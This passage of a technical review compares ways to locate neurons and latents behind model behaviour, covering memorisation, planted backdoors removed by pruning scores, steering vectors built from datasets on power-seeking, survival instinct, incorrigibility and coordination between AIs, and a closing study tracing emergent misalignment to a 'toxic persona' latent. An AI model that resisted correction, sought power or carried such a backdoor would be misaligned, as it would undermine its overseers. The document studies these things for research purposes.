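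The neurons that Hard Concrete chose for one passage were often involved in recalling others. Removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Recalling the order of the planets depended on some of the same neurons as recalling the order of the zodiac signs. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method fails to separate the passages or the model stores related passages in shared neurons.

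If an activation-difference analysis used other addresses as controls, it would cancel out the neurons they share with the target address, even if the model needs those neurons to recall the target.

The passages were also spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, removing about 300 neurons across 47 layers erased more of the target passage than removing 300 from a single layer. The only exception was the first layer, where removing neurons badly damaged the other passages too. Searching only one layer would therefore find only part of what the model uses to recall a passage.

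### Later tests give a different order

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) used the same five scores to delete planted memories, and the activation score did much better. The researchers trained small four-layer models on number sequences or Wikipedia text, some of which they had corrupted. In the "noise" version, random errors replaced some tokens. In the "backdoor" version, a trigger made the rest of the sequence repeat a single token. The researchers knew what the models had memorised but not where, so this is a deletion test like DEL. The table shows the results for number sequences.

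| Score | Noise still memorised | Accuracy | Backdoor still memorised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 34.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Hard Concrete | 9.1% | 94.7% | 0.2% | 96.9% |
| Slimming | 3.0% | 90.3% | 25.3% | 96.0% |
| Zero-out | 29.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.6% | 87.7% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Activations | 0.0% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

The activation score erased the noise completely but lowered accuracy by almost ten points, so general damage may explain part of its success. It also erased the backdoor completely, lowering accuracy by less than one point. With Wikipedia text, all five scores removed the noise completely and none removed the backdoor. A four-layer model trained on a single kind of sequence probably has fewer active but irrelevant neurons than Pythia-6.9B, which would help the activation score. *Mitigating Memorization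 Where It Happens* (2026) tested activations, Slimming and Hard Concrete on the same collection of models and also found that all three can suppress memorisation while considerably reducing accuracy, but fail on the backdoor in text.

Newer work supports learned masks as a family. Arora and colleagues tested their learned-mask method on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Their method significantly outperformed integrated gradients, interventions on one component at a time and two earlier kinds of learned mask, one of which uses the hard concrete distribution. Those tests replace activations with values from another input and have no planted answer. Arora and colleagues also describe earlier mask-learning methods as unstable and hard to tune, so their result does not show that Hard Concrete or Slimming would keep its lead elsewhere.

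Comparing two sets of inputs has had some success when the planted location was a whole layer. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) gave 15% of training examples wrong labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. They let this task change just two of the model's twelve layers, while a second task trained all of them. They then used a probe to tell mislabelled examples from clean ones by each layer's activations, and counted the layer where the probe improved most as the likely location. That layer was one of the correct two just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Gradients worked about equally well. Replacing or retraining layers almost always identified a correct layer, but they point out that these methods closely match the way they planted the memories.

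In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with known locations, though it can't settle the question for neurons. They planted invented people's personal data in models with one and seven billion parameters. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they trained input weights as well and mixed the planted data with ordinary text. They then checked whether three methods for deleting knowledge changed the right weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance, while a method given the locations reached 0.915.

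Boglioni and colleagues did not test activations, integrated gradients or the pruning scores. They also chose individual weights at random throughout most of the model, so each neuron has a similar share of the planted weights and there is no small group of neurons for a method to find. To test activation difference fairly, researchers would have to plant facts in a few chosen neurons by training both their input weights and their output vectors.

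## Mislabelled and corrupted examples in six behaviour datasets

Chang and colleagues planted memories in known neurons and counted how many of those neurons each method found. Anderson and colleagues added errors to known examples and measured how much the resulting difference vector changed. They used the vectors to steer language models, not to select neurons. But each coordinate of a difference vector is an activation difference, so bad examples affect both uses by distorting the same averages.

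### The data and the test

The experiments use three open models with three to seven billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The data cover six behaviours from evaluation sets by the AI company Anthropic: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, showing a survival instinct and resisting changes to one's goals (incorrigibility).

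Each behaviour has 1,000 pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Anderson and colleagues computed the difference vector from 800 pairs, corrupting up to 40% of them, and kept the other 200 for testing. To steer a model, they added α times the vector to its activations at one layer. They ran each experiment three times. The steering score is the average gap between the model's logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't.

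All six behaviours can be steered well with clean data, and corruption might destroy a weaker difference more easily. The researchers also tuned α on the clean vector and kept it fixed at every level of corruption, so a vector that becomes shorter automatically steers less.

### Random text

The mildest form of corruption replaced some of the responses with strings of random characters in the same range of lengths as the real responses.

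Replacing part of both sets with random text barely changed the vector's direction but made it shorter. If a share p of each set becomes random text with average activation R, the target average is (1 − p)T + pR and the control average is (1 − p)C + pR, where T and C are the original averages. Subtracting cancels R and leaves (1 − p)(T − C), so with 40% random text the vector should keep about 60% of its length. Steering still worked nearly as well for most behaviours and models.

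The cancellation works only if the random text affects both sets equally. Suppose a faulty program fills 10% of the target set with random text and the control set is clean. A neuron whose activation rises by 5 standard deviations on random text will then show an activation difference of 0.5 standard deviations, although it has nothing to do with the behaviour. Anderson and colleagues did not test this case, which could easily arise when the targets and controls come from different sources.

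### Swapped labels

Next, the researchers swapped the two responses in some of the pairs. Swapping a share p of the pairs makes a share p of the examples in each set wrong, so the mislabelling factor 1 − a − b becomes 1 − 2p. Each swapped pair does twice the damage of a random pair, because it removes a correct difference and adds an opposite one.

| Corrupted pairs | Predicted length, random text | Predicted length, swapped labels |
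|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in their measurements, though they do not derive these factors. Swapping labels shortened the vector much more than random text did and changed its direction even less. For most behaviours, steering became markedly worse once they swapped more than 20% of the pairs.

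At 20%, the predicted vector has lost two fifths of its length, so it is surprising that steering held up so well. The choice of α may be one reason. The researchers used the largest value at which more steering still improved the score, and the score probably levels off near that point. If so, a somewhat shorter vector would lower the score only slightly.

The formula depends on the share of swapped pairs, not their number, so it also predicts that more data will not help. Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8,068 training pairs. The results varied less between runs, but corruption still weakened steering. Increasing α would help, since the direction is nearly right. At 30% corruption, multiplying α by 2.5 would restore the expected length.

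### Examples of another behaviour

The most harmful corruption replaced some pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. If a share p of the pairs for behaviour A now shows behaviour B, the expected vector is

v = (1 − p) × v_A + p × v_B

This vector points partly towards B. How far it turns depends on the cosine similarity of the two clean vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows what the formula predicts at 40% corruption for three similarities that Anderson and colleagues measured in Llama, if both clean vectors have length 1. The last two columns give the vector's component in the direction of each behaviour.

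| Behaviour A, and B injected into it | Similarity | Turn | Towards A, clean → corrupted | Towards B, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, incorrigibility | −0.67 | 42° | 1 → 0.33 | −0.67 → 0.00 |
| Immediate reward, power | −0.12 | 36° | 1 → 0.55 | −0.12 → 0.33 |
| Coordination, power | 0.80 | 15° | 1 → 0.92 | 0.80 → 0.88 |

The experiments mostly agree. When the two behaviours had opposing vectors, steering towards A became less effective and the score for B rose. When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and steering towards A sometimes improved. In a minority of cases in Mistral and OLMo, the score for B did not rise.

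A higher score for B can mean that the vector has stopped suppressing B rather than started promoting it. In the first row, the clean vector pushes the model away from incorrigibility and the corrupted one does not. The second row is a clearer example of the data introducing an unwanted behaviour.

The coordination and incorrigibility vectors point in nearly opposite directions, although one would expect an AI that coordinates with other AIs to be incorrigible too. Anderson and colleagues obtained the incorrigibility vector by reversing a dataset on corrigibility, so the coordination vector resembles the one for accepting correction. Perhaps both of these contain a component for agreeing to a request. If so, even the clean vectors mix the intended behaviour with something else.

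Such corruption could be hard to notice because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, the intended behaviour may change little while another one appears. Corrupted vectors also barely changed scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge. The main results come from multiple-choice questions, but the researchers also had a language model rate free-form answers from 0 to 10. These ratings were noisier but broadly agreed with the multiple-choice results.

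### A more robust average

A natural remedy is to use an average that bad examples cannot easily distort. Anderson and colleagues tried several and had the most success with Lee and Valiant's method from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions* (2022). Anderson and Phillips adapted it for practical use in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), as follows.

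1. Take half of the examples in a set and split them into ten groups. Average each group, then take the median of the ten averages for each coordinate. This gives a rough centre.
2. Measure how far every example lies from the rough centre, and discard the farthest ones. The number to discard is the researcher's guess at how many are corrupt.
3. Use the remaining examples from the other half to correct the rough centre.

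The researcher does this separately for the target set and the control set, then subtracts as usual.

The method's mathematical guarantee does not apply here. It covers independent samples from a single distribution, without planted errors, and even at its loosest settings it requires tens of billions of examples, though Lee and Valiant did not try to reduce the constants. The case for using the method on 800 pairs therefore rests only on experiments.

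With up to 30% random text, the robust vector steered as well as one computed from the clean examples alone. With swapped labels, it steered almost as well, except at 40% corruption. It restored much of the lost length but did not improve the direction. It also removed most of the effect of injected behaviours whose vectors opposed the intended one. When the data were clean, it did almost no harm.

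The method was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples were mixed in with the wealth-seeking ones, the robust vector ended up closer to power-seeking than the ordinary corrupted vector did. Anderson and colleagues think the method discarded correct examples and kept the wrong ones.

Distance from the average doesn't reliably identify wrong examples when there are thousands of coordinates. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A correct example then lies about √4096 = 64 from the average. If the wrong examples are shifted by 10 in one direction, they lie about √(4096 + 100) ≈ 64.8 away. The distances of correct examples vary by about 0.7, so a random wrong example is farther out than a random correct one only 78% of the time. Anyone who knew the direction of the shift could separate the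 two groups almost perfectly, but the method isn't given that direction.

More sophisticated methods are designed to find that direction. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, performed most consistently in Anderson and Phillips' tests on artificial data, but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Most of the alternatives gave nearly the same result as the ordinary average. Anderson and colleagues attribute these results to activations that do not follow a bell curve, and probably also to the shortage of examples relative to coordinates. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because even with 8,068 pairs the Lee–Valiant method repaired only part of the damage.

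They also tried subtracting within each pair first, then taking a robust average of the differences. This should make swapped pairs stand out, since their differences point in the opposite direction, but this method usually worked less well.

### From steering to selecting neurons

Selecting neurons depends less on the length of the vector than steering does. Swapped labels don't change the neurons' expected order, so the risk is sampling error. In the invented network from the second section, with 800 inputs per set, the top 50 would still contain nearly all 50 real neurons with 30% of the labels swapped, and about 30 of them with 40% swapped. With 8,068 inputs per set, the top 50 would contain all of them even with 40% swapped. More data can therefore correct the selection of neurons even where it does not correct steering at a fixed strength.

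Choosing the top neurons from a vector is more sensitive to small changes in the vector's direction than steering with it. Anderson and colleagues used artificial activations to rotate a vector by a chosen angle, and found that steering tolerated moderate rotations. Results varied widely between runs, and some rotated vectors steered better than the original. Steering uses all the coordinates, so small errors in many of them may not matter, but the same errors can change which neurons make the top list when several are close to the cut-off.

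For example, suppose the coordinates of a clean vector follow a bell curve, and corruption adds an independent error of similar size to each. If the corrupted vector has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the clean one, only about 77% of the top 1% of coordinates stay in the top 1%. At a similarity of 0.95, about 64% do. A graph showing an almost unchanged angle is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons are the same. The top 1% would change less if a few coordinates had much larger differences than the rest.

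Examples of another behaviour do the most harm to selection too, but how much depends on how the researcher chooses the neurons. With 20% of the pairs replaced, a neuron that responds only to the injected behaviour, by one s, has an expected difference of 0.2s, while a neuron for the intended behaviour has 0.8s. A short list of the highest scores would leave out the first neuron. But with 800 inputs per set, a cut-off of 3.29 standard errors is only 0.16s, and about three quarters of neurons like the first would pass.

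Robust averages can also discard informative values. Anderson and Phillips include a simple method that discards the highest and lowest values of each coordinate separately. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on 15% of the targets and 0 on everything else, its ordinary activation difference is 1.5. Discarding the top and bottom 20% of its activations reduces the difference to zero, because every activation of 10 is removed. The Lee–Valiant method discards whole examples, which makes this less likely, but it could still remove the few examples on which a neuron fires strongly.

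### How stable are the selected neurons?

The selected neurons can also vary with the sample of examples, even when nobody has corrupted the data. In *RACE*, the neurons selected from 100 programming problems had an overlap of 0.82 with those selected from the full set, and using 200 problems raised the overlap to 0.89. *RACE* also removes neurons that score highly on general reference text, then suppresses the top 1% of those left in each layer. Replacing Wikipedia with a broad sample of web pages as the reference text changed the model's scores on six benchmarks by at most about three percentage points. The two selections therefore have similar effects, though they may contain different neurons.

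In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected "safety neurons" by their weights in a probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they repeated the selection with a different set of harmful prompts, the two lists of neurons overlapped by an average of 90.2% across ten models. But they used the same harmless prompts in both analyses, so any peculiarity of those prompts would have helped to select the same neurons twice.

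Retraining the probe with a different random seed reduced the average overlap to 76.8%, and to 63.3% in one model. A difference of means involves no training, so the seed doesn't affect it.

The results for "hallucination neurons", whose activity predicts that an answer will be wrong, are much less stable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* selected them in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The lists from general trivia and biomedical questions contained 14 different neurons between them, and four were on both lists. Another pair of lists shared one neuron, and the remaining pair shared none. Four shared neurons are still far more than chance would produce among 348,160 candidates. Probes trained on one set of questions also worked on the others, so different neurons seem to carry much of the same information.

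The probe in that experiment has a penalty that favours using few neurons. If two neurons carry the same signal, it can keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample may reverse the choice. Activation difference would tend to select both, as Probeless did in M-BERT. An activation-difference analysis may therefore be more stable than these low overlaps suggest.

Even the way activity is measured can change which neurons are selected. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) looked for neurons that reveal medical hallucinations in four language models and measured activity in two ways, one of them the raw activation. The two lists of top 50 neurons had one to four neurons in common, depending on the model. With 500 neurons per list, the overlap was still below 8%.

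Attribution has similar problems. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used it to find the neurons that detect repeated sequences in two protein language models, and ran the analysis with five random seeds. Of the neurons selected at least once, 3,394 of 9,461 in one model and 3,510 of 19,233 in the other were selected with four or more seeds. The results for whole attention heads were more stable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace part of the instability to the components' effects, which varied greatly from one input to the next even when measured exactly, by intervention.

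More data can reduce some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compare how circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, vary with new examples of the same kind and with rephrased prompts. A better attribution method greatly reduced the variation between samples, but rephrasing still changed the circuit, because different templates tend to activate different components. Thousands of sentences from one template could therefore give a very stable list of neurons that matter only for that template.

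A researcher can estimate the variation between samples by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original with replacement and repeating the analysis on each. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses bootstrapping to test whether a neuron keeps the same interpretation, and it could also show how often a neuron appears on the list. To include the effect of wording, the researcher would have to draw whole templates instead of single sentences. Like splitting the data in half, bootstrapping cannot reveal systematic errors, because every new dataset contains them too.

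## Control inputs that differ in topic or form

In what they call a toy experiment, Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a systematic difference between the target and control inputs to measure how much harm such a difference can do. The experiment tests steering vectors and does not select neurons.

### A planted topic

The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench. Xenos and colleagues sorted the instructions into five topic groups by the similarity of their activations and built two datasets of equal size. The balanced dataset kept the topics in their natural proportions. The skewed dataset took about 90% of its examples from one group. A language model then rated the steered text on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

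The plain vector in this experiment is the target concept's average activation minus the average of all the class averages, including the target's own. With C classes, this works out as

plain vector = (C − 1)/C × (target average − average of the other classes' averages)

It therefore points in the same direction as an ordinary difference vector whose control set pools all the other concepts. A topic equally common in every class would cancel out, so the skew did harm only if it affected the classes unequally.

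| Vector | Score, balanced data | Score, skewed data | Cosine with topic direction, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Plain, topic direction deleted | not reported | 0.583 | 0 |
| Projected | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

A cosine of 0.849 means that 72% of the plain vector's squared length lies along the topic direction. The researchers scale every vector to the same length before adding it, so at a given strength, the part that can represent the concept has at most 53% of the added vector's length.

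Deleting the topic direction u from the plain vector δ, by computing δ − u(u · δ), repaired the damage completely, but it requires knowing which topic is over-represented. The repaired vector scored slightly higher than the plain vector from balanced data. That may be because natural proportions already contain some imbalance, or the gap may be chance, since there were only ten concepts.

### How the projection works

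The projection needs labels for the concepts but none for the topics. It has five steps.

1. Average the activations of each class, then average those averages. Subtract the result, the grand mean, from every activation.
2. For each class, measure how far its examples lie from the grand mean in every direction. The matrix S, the average of h hᵀ over the class's centred activations h, holds this information. For a direction w of length 1, wᵀSw is the average squared distance along w.
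3. Subtract r times the other classes' average matrix from the target's matrix. The weight r sets how strongly to penalise directions in which the other classes vary.
4. Find the k perpendicular directions with the highest values in the resulting matrix, which are its leading eigenvectors.
5. Keep only the part of the plain vector that lies within those k directions.

An invented example shows why this can remove a topic that nobody has labelled. Suppose there are ten classes, and travel writing makes up 90% of the examples in the target class and 20% of those in each of the other nine. One coordinate is 1 for travel writing and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 for the target concept and 0 otherwise. No other coordinate varies.

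| Direction | Spread in target | Average spread in other classes | Value with r = 1 | Value with r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Topic | 0.487 | 0.165 | 0.32 | −1.16 |

The plain vector has a cosine of 0.57 with the topic direction. If we keep only the best direction, the cosine falls only to 0.55 with r = 1, but to 0.24 with r = 10. The choice of r also mattered on real data. On AxBench with Llama-3.1-8B, Xenos and colleagues scored 0.61 with r fixed at 1 and 0.75 when they chose r for each concept, with k = 32 both times.

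The method works only if the topic also appears in the other classes. If none of them contained any travel writing, the topic's value would be 0.75 − 0.008r and the concept's 0.81 − 0.01r. No value of r would remove the topic and keep the concept, so the data would give no way to tell them apart.

Ranking neurons by a projected vector could also mislead, because each coordinate of the projected vector mixes several coordinates of the original. A neuron can get a high score even if its own average activation is the same on targets and controls.

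### Sentences against non-words

In real studies, nobody plants the difference, so readers have to look for it in the inputs. For example, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) takes a contrast that brain researchers use to find language regions and applies it to language models. It compares 240 sentences of 12 words with 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "momp" and "detlerence". Its units are the entries of the residual stream after each layer, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them. The paper computes a Welch t-statistic for each unit and keeps the units with the highest positive values.

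They then set the selected units to zero in ten models and gave the models three collections of language tests. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest. The table shows scores averaged over the models and collections.

| Units set to zero | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

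The effect of zeroing the smallest set varied a lot between models. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 language units lowered the average from 69.7 to 45.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 163 language units lowered it only from 77.1 to 75.4.

These results show that the models need the selected units, but they don't show what the units do. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in grammar, meaning, vocabulary and predictability, and also in how the model's tokenizer splits them. A non-word usually takes several tokens. To keep the lengths equal, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input after 12 tokens, so if each non-word takes three tokens, only the first four remain. The activation comes from the last token, which will usually be a whole word in a sentence and often a fragment in a string of non-words. A unit that is active at the end of a complete word could therefore be mistaken for a language unit.

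Some other evidence counts against such simple explanations. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the selected units on four kinds of new input: sentences, scrambled sentences, sentences with invented content words, and scrambled non-words. On average, the units responded in a pattern similar to that of the brain's language regions, which respond most to sentences. Scrambled sentences also contain real words, so a preference for real words cannot explain the whole pattern. The units also responded less to arithmetic, computer code and random characters. But these results are averages over hundreds or thousands of units, some of which may still respond to something trivial.

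Specificity is harder to establish. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails any task presented in words. Low scores on a mathematics test therefore would not show that the units also do mathematics.

### Harder arithmetic and stories about beliefs

The same study used two other contrasts from brain research. One compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. The other compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text to find units for theory of mind.

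Both have obvious mismatches. The hard problems use numbers from 100 to 200 and the easy ones use numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would score highly. The belief stories are about what people think, while the others need no human characters, so a unit that responds to people would also score highly. With only ten stories per set, sampling error is large too.

The ablation results were mixed. Zeroing the arithmetic units, 1% of the total, lowered the ten models' average accuracy on a multiple-choice mathematics test from 37.5% to 34.3%. Zeroing as many random units lowered it to 35.7%. Guessing would give 25%. On false-belief questions, average accuracy fell from 61.7% to 50.9% when the belief units were zeroed and to 53.8% when random ones were. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that only some of the models have specialised units for these abilities.

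Even some of the positive cases are doubtful. Ablating units for demanding reasoning should reduce accuracy most on the hardest problems, and the researchers name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of three models with this pattern. But its accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest problems and by less than 5 on the hardest. The test is inconclusive because accuracy on the hardest problems was only 32% before the ablation, so it had less room to fall.

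Jamaa and colleagues repeated both contrasts in 16 models with six benchmarks. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units did. Their comparison with the "least active" units is weaker evidence against the method than it appears. These units have the lowest t-statistics, which means that they were more active on the controls than on the targets. In the arithmetic contrast, they were more active on easy arithmetic, so a model may well need them for mathematics.

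The arithmetic units' greater effect on theory-of-mind tasks is also open to interpretation, because the belief contrast has ten inputs per set while the arithmetic contrast has 100, so the list of belief units probably contains more sampling error. Jamaa and colleagues recommend adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks to the reasoning sets, and a second collection of stories to the theory-of-mind sets.

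### An older objection to subtraction

Better matching does not solve every problem with subtraction. Brain researchers who subtract one condition from another usually assume "pure insertion". *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes this as the assumption that mental processes are separable and hardly influence each other. Under this assumption, adding a process to a task adds that process's activity and leaves the rest unchanged.

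*The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) gives a counterexample. A region in the lower part of the temporal lobe is active when people recognise objects. Retrieving a name does not activate it by itself, but strongly changes its response to objects. A researcher who looked only for activity caused by name retrieval would miss the region's part in naming.

Neural networks can violate the assumption just as easily, because their activation functions are nonlinear. The following example uses the activations of two invented neurons on four prompts.

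| Prompt | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | 8 | 4 |
| Longest river in Ireland | 4 | 0 |
| Capital of France | 4 | 0 |
| Longest river in France | 0 | 0 |

P adds 4 for Ireland and 4 for capitals. Q is active only when the two occur together, so it is the better candidate for the fact about Dublin. Yet both neurons have an activation difference of 4, whether the control is the Irish river or the French capital. To tell them apart, the researcher has to compare the differences themselves:

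interaction = (Irish capital − Irish river) − (French capital − French river)

This is (8 − 4) − (4 − 0) = 0 for P and (4 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 4 for Q. The activation function alone can produce a neuron like Q. If we lower P's input by 4 and cut off negative values, its activations become 4, 0, 0 and 0, the same as Q's.

Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, recommend designs of this kind, called factorial designs, because they measure the interaction directly. However, the interaction estimate is less precise than a simple difference and needs twice as many inputs. With 100 inputs for each of the four prompt types in the invented network, the standard error is 0.20s for the interaction and 0.14s for a simple difference.

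### Interventions also need a control

Activation patching measures effects on the output, but it still compares two runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of the second run can change the result.

One of their examples is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". They run the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version, then run the corrupted version again with some activations copied from the uncorrupted run. If "Paris" becomes more likely again, the copied activations matter. They corrupt the prompt either by adding strong random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Eiffel Tower" or by replacing the landmark with a similar one, the Colosseum.

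One experiment in GPT-2 XL copied the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when the landmark was replaced instead. Across different numbers of copied layers, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement.

Part of the reason may be that the two versions remove different information. "The Colosseum" still indicates that the subject is a landmark and the answer is a city, so copying activations that carry only this information changes little. Noise removes this information, so copying the same activations helps restore the answer. Gradient attribution also misses information shared by both runs, because it gives a neuron with the same activation in both a score of zero, however much that neuron matters to the answer.

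Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also puts the network in states it never normally enters. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that produce this answer in GPT-2 small. When Zhang and Nanda measured changes in the answer's probability, each kind of corruption detected six of 13 such heads, but not the same six. Noise also made one head appear harmful, although earlier evidence indicated that it helps. That head normally attends to the repeated name, but it largely stopped doing so under noise.

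They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, though they do not call the results from noise illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave the sharper peak.

Matching the prompts' words does not remove every difference either. Suppose the target prompt is "The capital of Ireland is" and the control is "Name the longest river in Ireland:". A neuron that activates on the word "is" may make the model answer immediately instead of starting a new line. Patching it would change the probability of "Dublin", so the neuron would pass a causal test even though it has nothing to do with Ireland.

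### Checking a control set

Minimal pairs prevent differences in length, wording and format, because target and control differ by only a word or two. For arithmetic, comparing "157 + 168" with "111 + 122" would vary the difficulty but not the number of digits. The two sets could still differ in how much processing they require. *An information theory account of cognitive control* raises this possibility about brain imaging. With a language model, a researcher can easily check part of this by comparing the average log-probability of the tokens in each set. However, very close matching can hide the units the researcher is looking for. If the control is a story in which a character sees the object being moved, both stories include human characters, but the model may still track that character's beliefs, and subtraction would cancel the units that do so.

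Researchers can balance the two sets only for topics and styles they have identified. One way to identify them is to train a classifier on word counts alone. If it separates the two sets, the words it relies on show what to balance.

Comparing against several different controls exposes neurons that respond to a peculiarity of one control set. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives the same general advice for brain research. A strict rule is to score each neuron by its smallest difference from any control. A neuron with differences of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1 scores 0.1, and one with 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 scores 0.8. In steering, Xenos and colleagues got most of the benefit of additional concepts from five to ten of them, and 50 worked worse than 20.

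To find how many neurons would pass the selection because of sampling error alone, the researcher shuffles the labels by assigning the inputs to the two sets at random, then repeats the selection and counts the neurons that pass. With ten stories per set there are 184,756 possible assignments, which is more than enough. If the data contain several versions of each question, all versions of a question must stay in the same set. Like the random labels in the grammar study, shuffling cannot detect a difference in topic or format. The test must also include the selection step. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran a test with 10,000 shuffles, but it compared how well language units and random units predict brain activity, so it did not check how they chose the units.

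Testing on data from another source can show whether a difference depends on the quirks of a particular author, template or collection. A neuron selected on one source should show a similar difference on the other without being reselected. The new sentences and non-words in the language study provide only part of this check, because they had the same basic forms as the originals. Even a new source may have the same mismatch as the original, since stories about false beliefs contain people no matter who writes them.

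## Tracing misaligned answers to internal units: activation difference against attribution

Control texts that differ from the targets in only one respect are hard to write. A researcher who wants to know what training changed can avoid this problem by running the same prompts through a model before and after the training. Researchers at OpenAI used this design to find out why a model gives harmful answers, and later tested it against attribution. The design is closely related to activation-difference analysis, but it compares two models and examines SAE latents instead of neurons.

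### Ranking latents by what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. If the dataset contains bad examples from one narrow field, such as wrong health advice or insecure code, the model may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched for the latents responsible in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer, then followed four steps.

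1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that invite misaligned answers, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. Compute how much each latent's average activation rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest increase, averaged over nine misaligned versions of the model.
3. Steer the original model with each of these latents by adding a multiple of the latent's direction at every token, and have a language model grade the answers.
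4. Adjust the strength for the most effective latents so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.

The strongest latent had the tenth-largest increase in activation. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona" because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The four strongest latents ranked in the top 100 by activation difference, but the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd, so a shortlist of 100 would have excluded them.

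Steering takes much more computation than ranking, because the model has to write many answers for each latent. The procedure therefore never tests the 99.95% of latents outside the shortlist, and the shortlist can easily miss a latent that matters. Suppose a latent's activation is 2 both before and after fine-tuning, but later layers become eight times as sensitive to it. Its contribution to a harmful answer might rise from 0.2 to 1.6, while its activation difference stays at zero.

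A clear activation difference can also appear without a measurable change in the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic-persona latent became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The latent could therefore be useful as an early warning of misalignment.

They describe their setting as relatively easy. The misbehaviour was already known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes inside the model.

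### Scoring latents by their contribution to an answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first step with a score that needs only one model. They chose prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answers badly and sometimes acceptably, and looked for the latents that made the bad answer more likely.

For one latent, let p_t be the component of the running state along the latent's direction at token t of the prompt, and p̄ the average of this component over a wide range of text. Let g_t be the rate at which the answer's log-probability rises with p_t. The first-order attribution g_t × (p_t − p̄) then estimates how much the log-probability would fall if p_t returned to its average. Averaging over the tokens of the prompt and subtracting the result for the acceptable answer gives

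score = mean of g_t(bad) × (p_t − p̄) − mean of g_t(acceptable) × (p_t − p̄)

The final score is the average over all pairs of answers.

A language model processes text from left to right, so the answer cannot affect the activations of the prompt that precedes it. The component p_t is therefore the same for both answers, and the score simplifies to

score = mean of [g_t(bad) − g_t(acceptable)] × (p_t − p̄)

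The activation difference between the two answers, measured at the same tokens, would be zero for every latent. Only the gradients show which answer a latent promotes.

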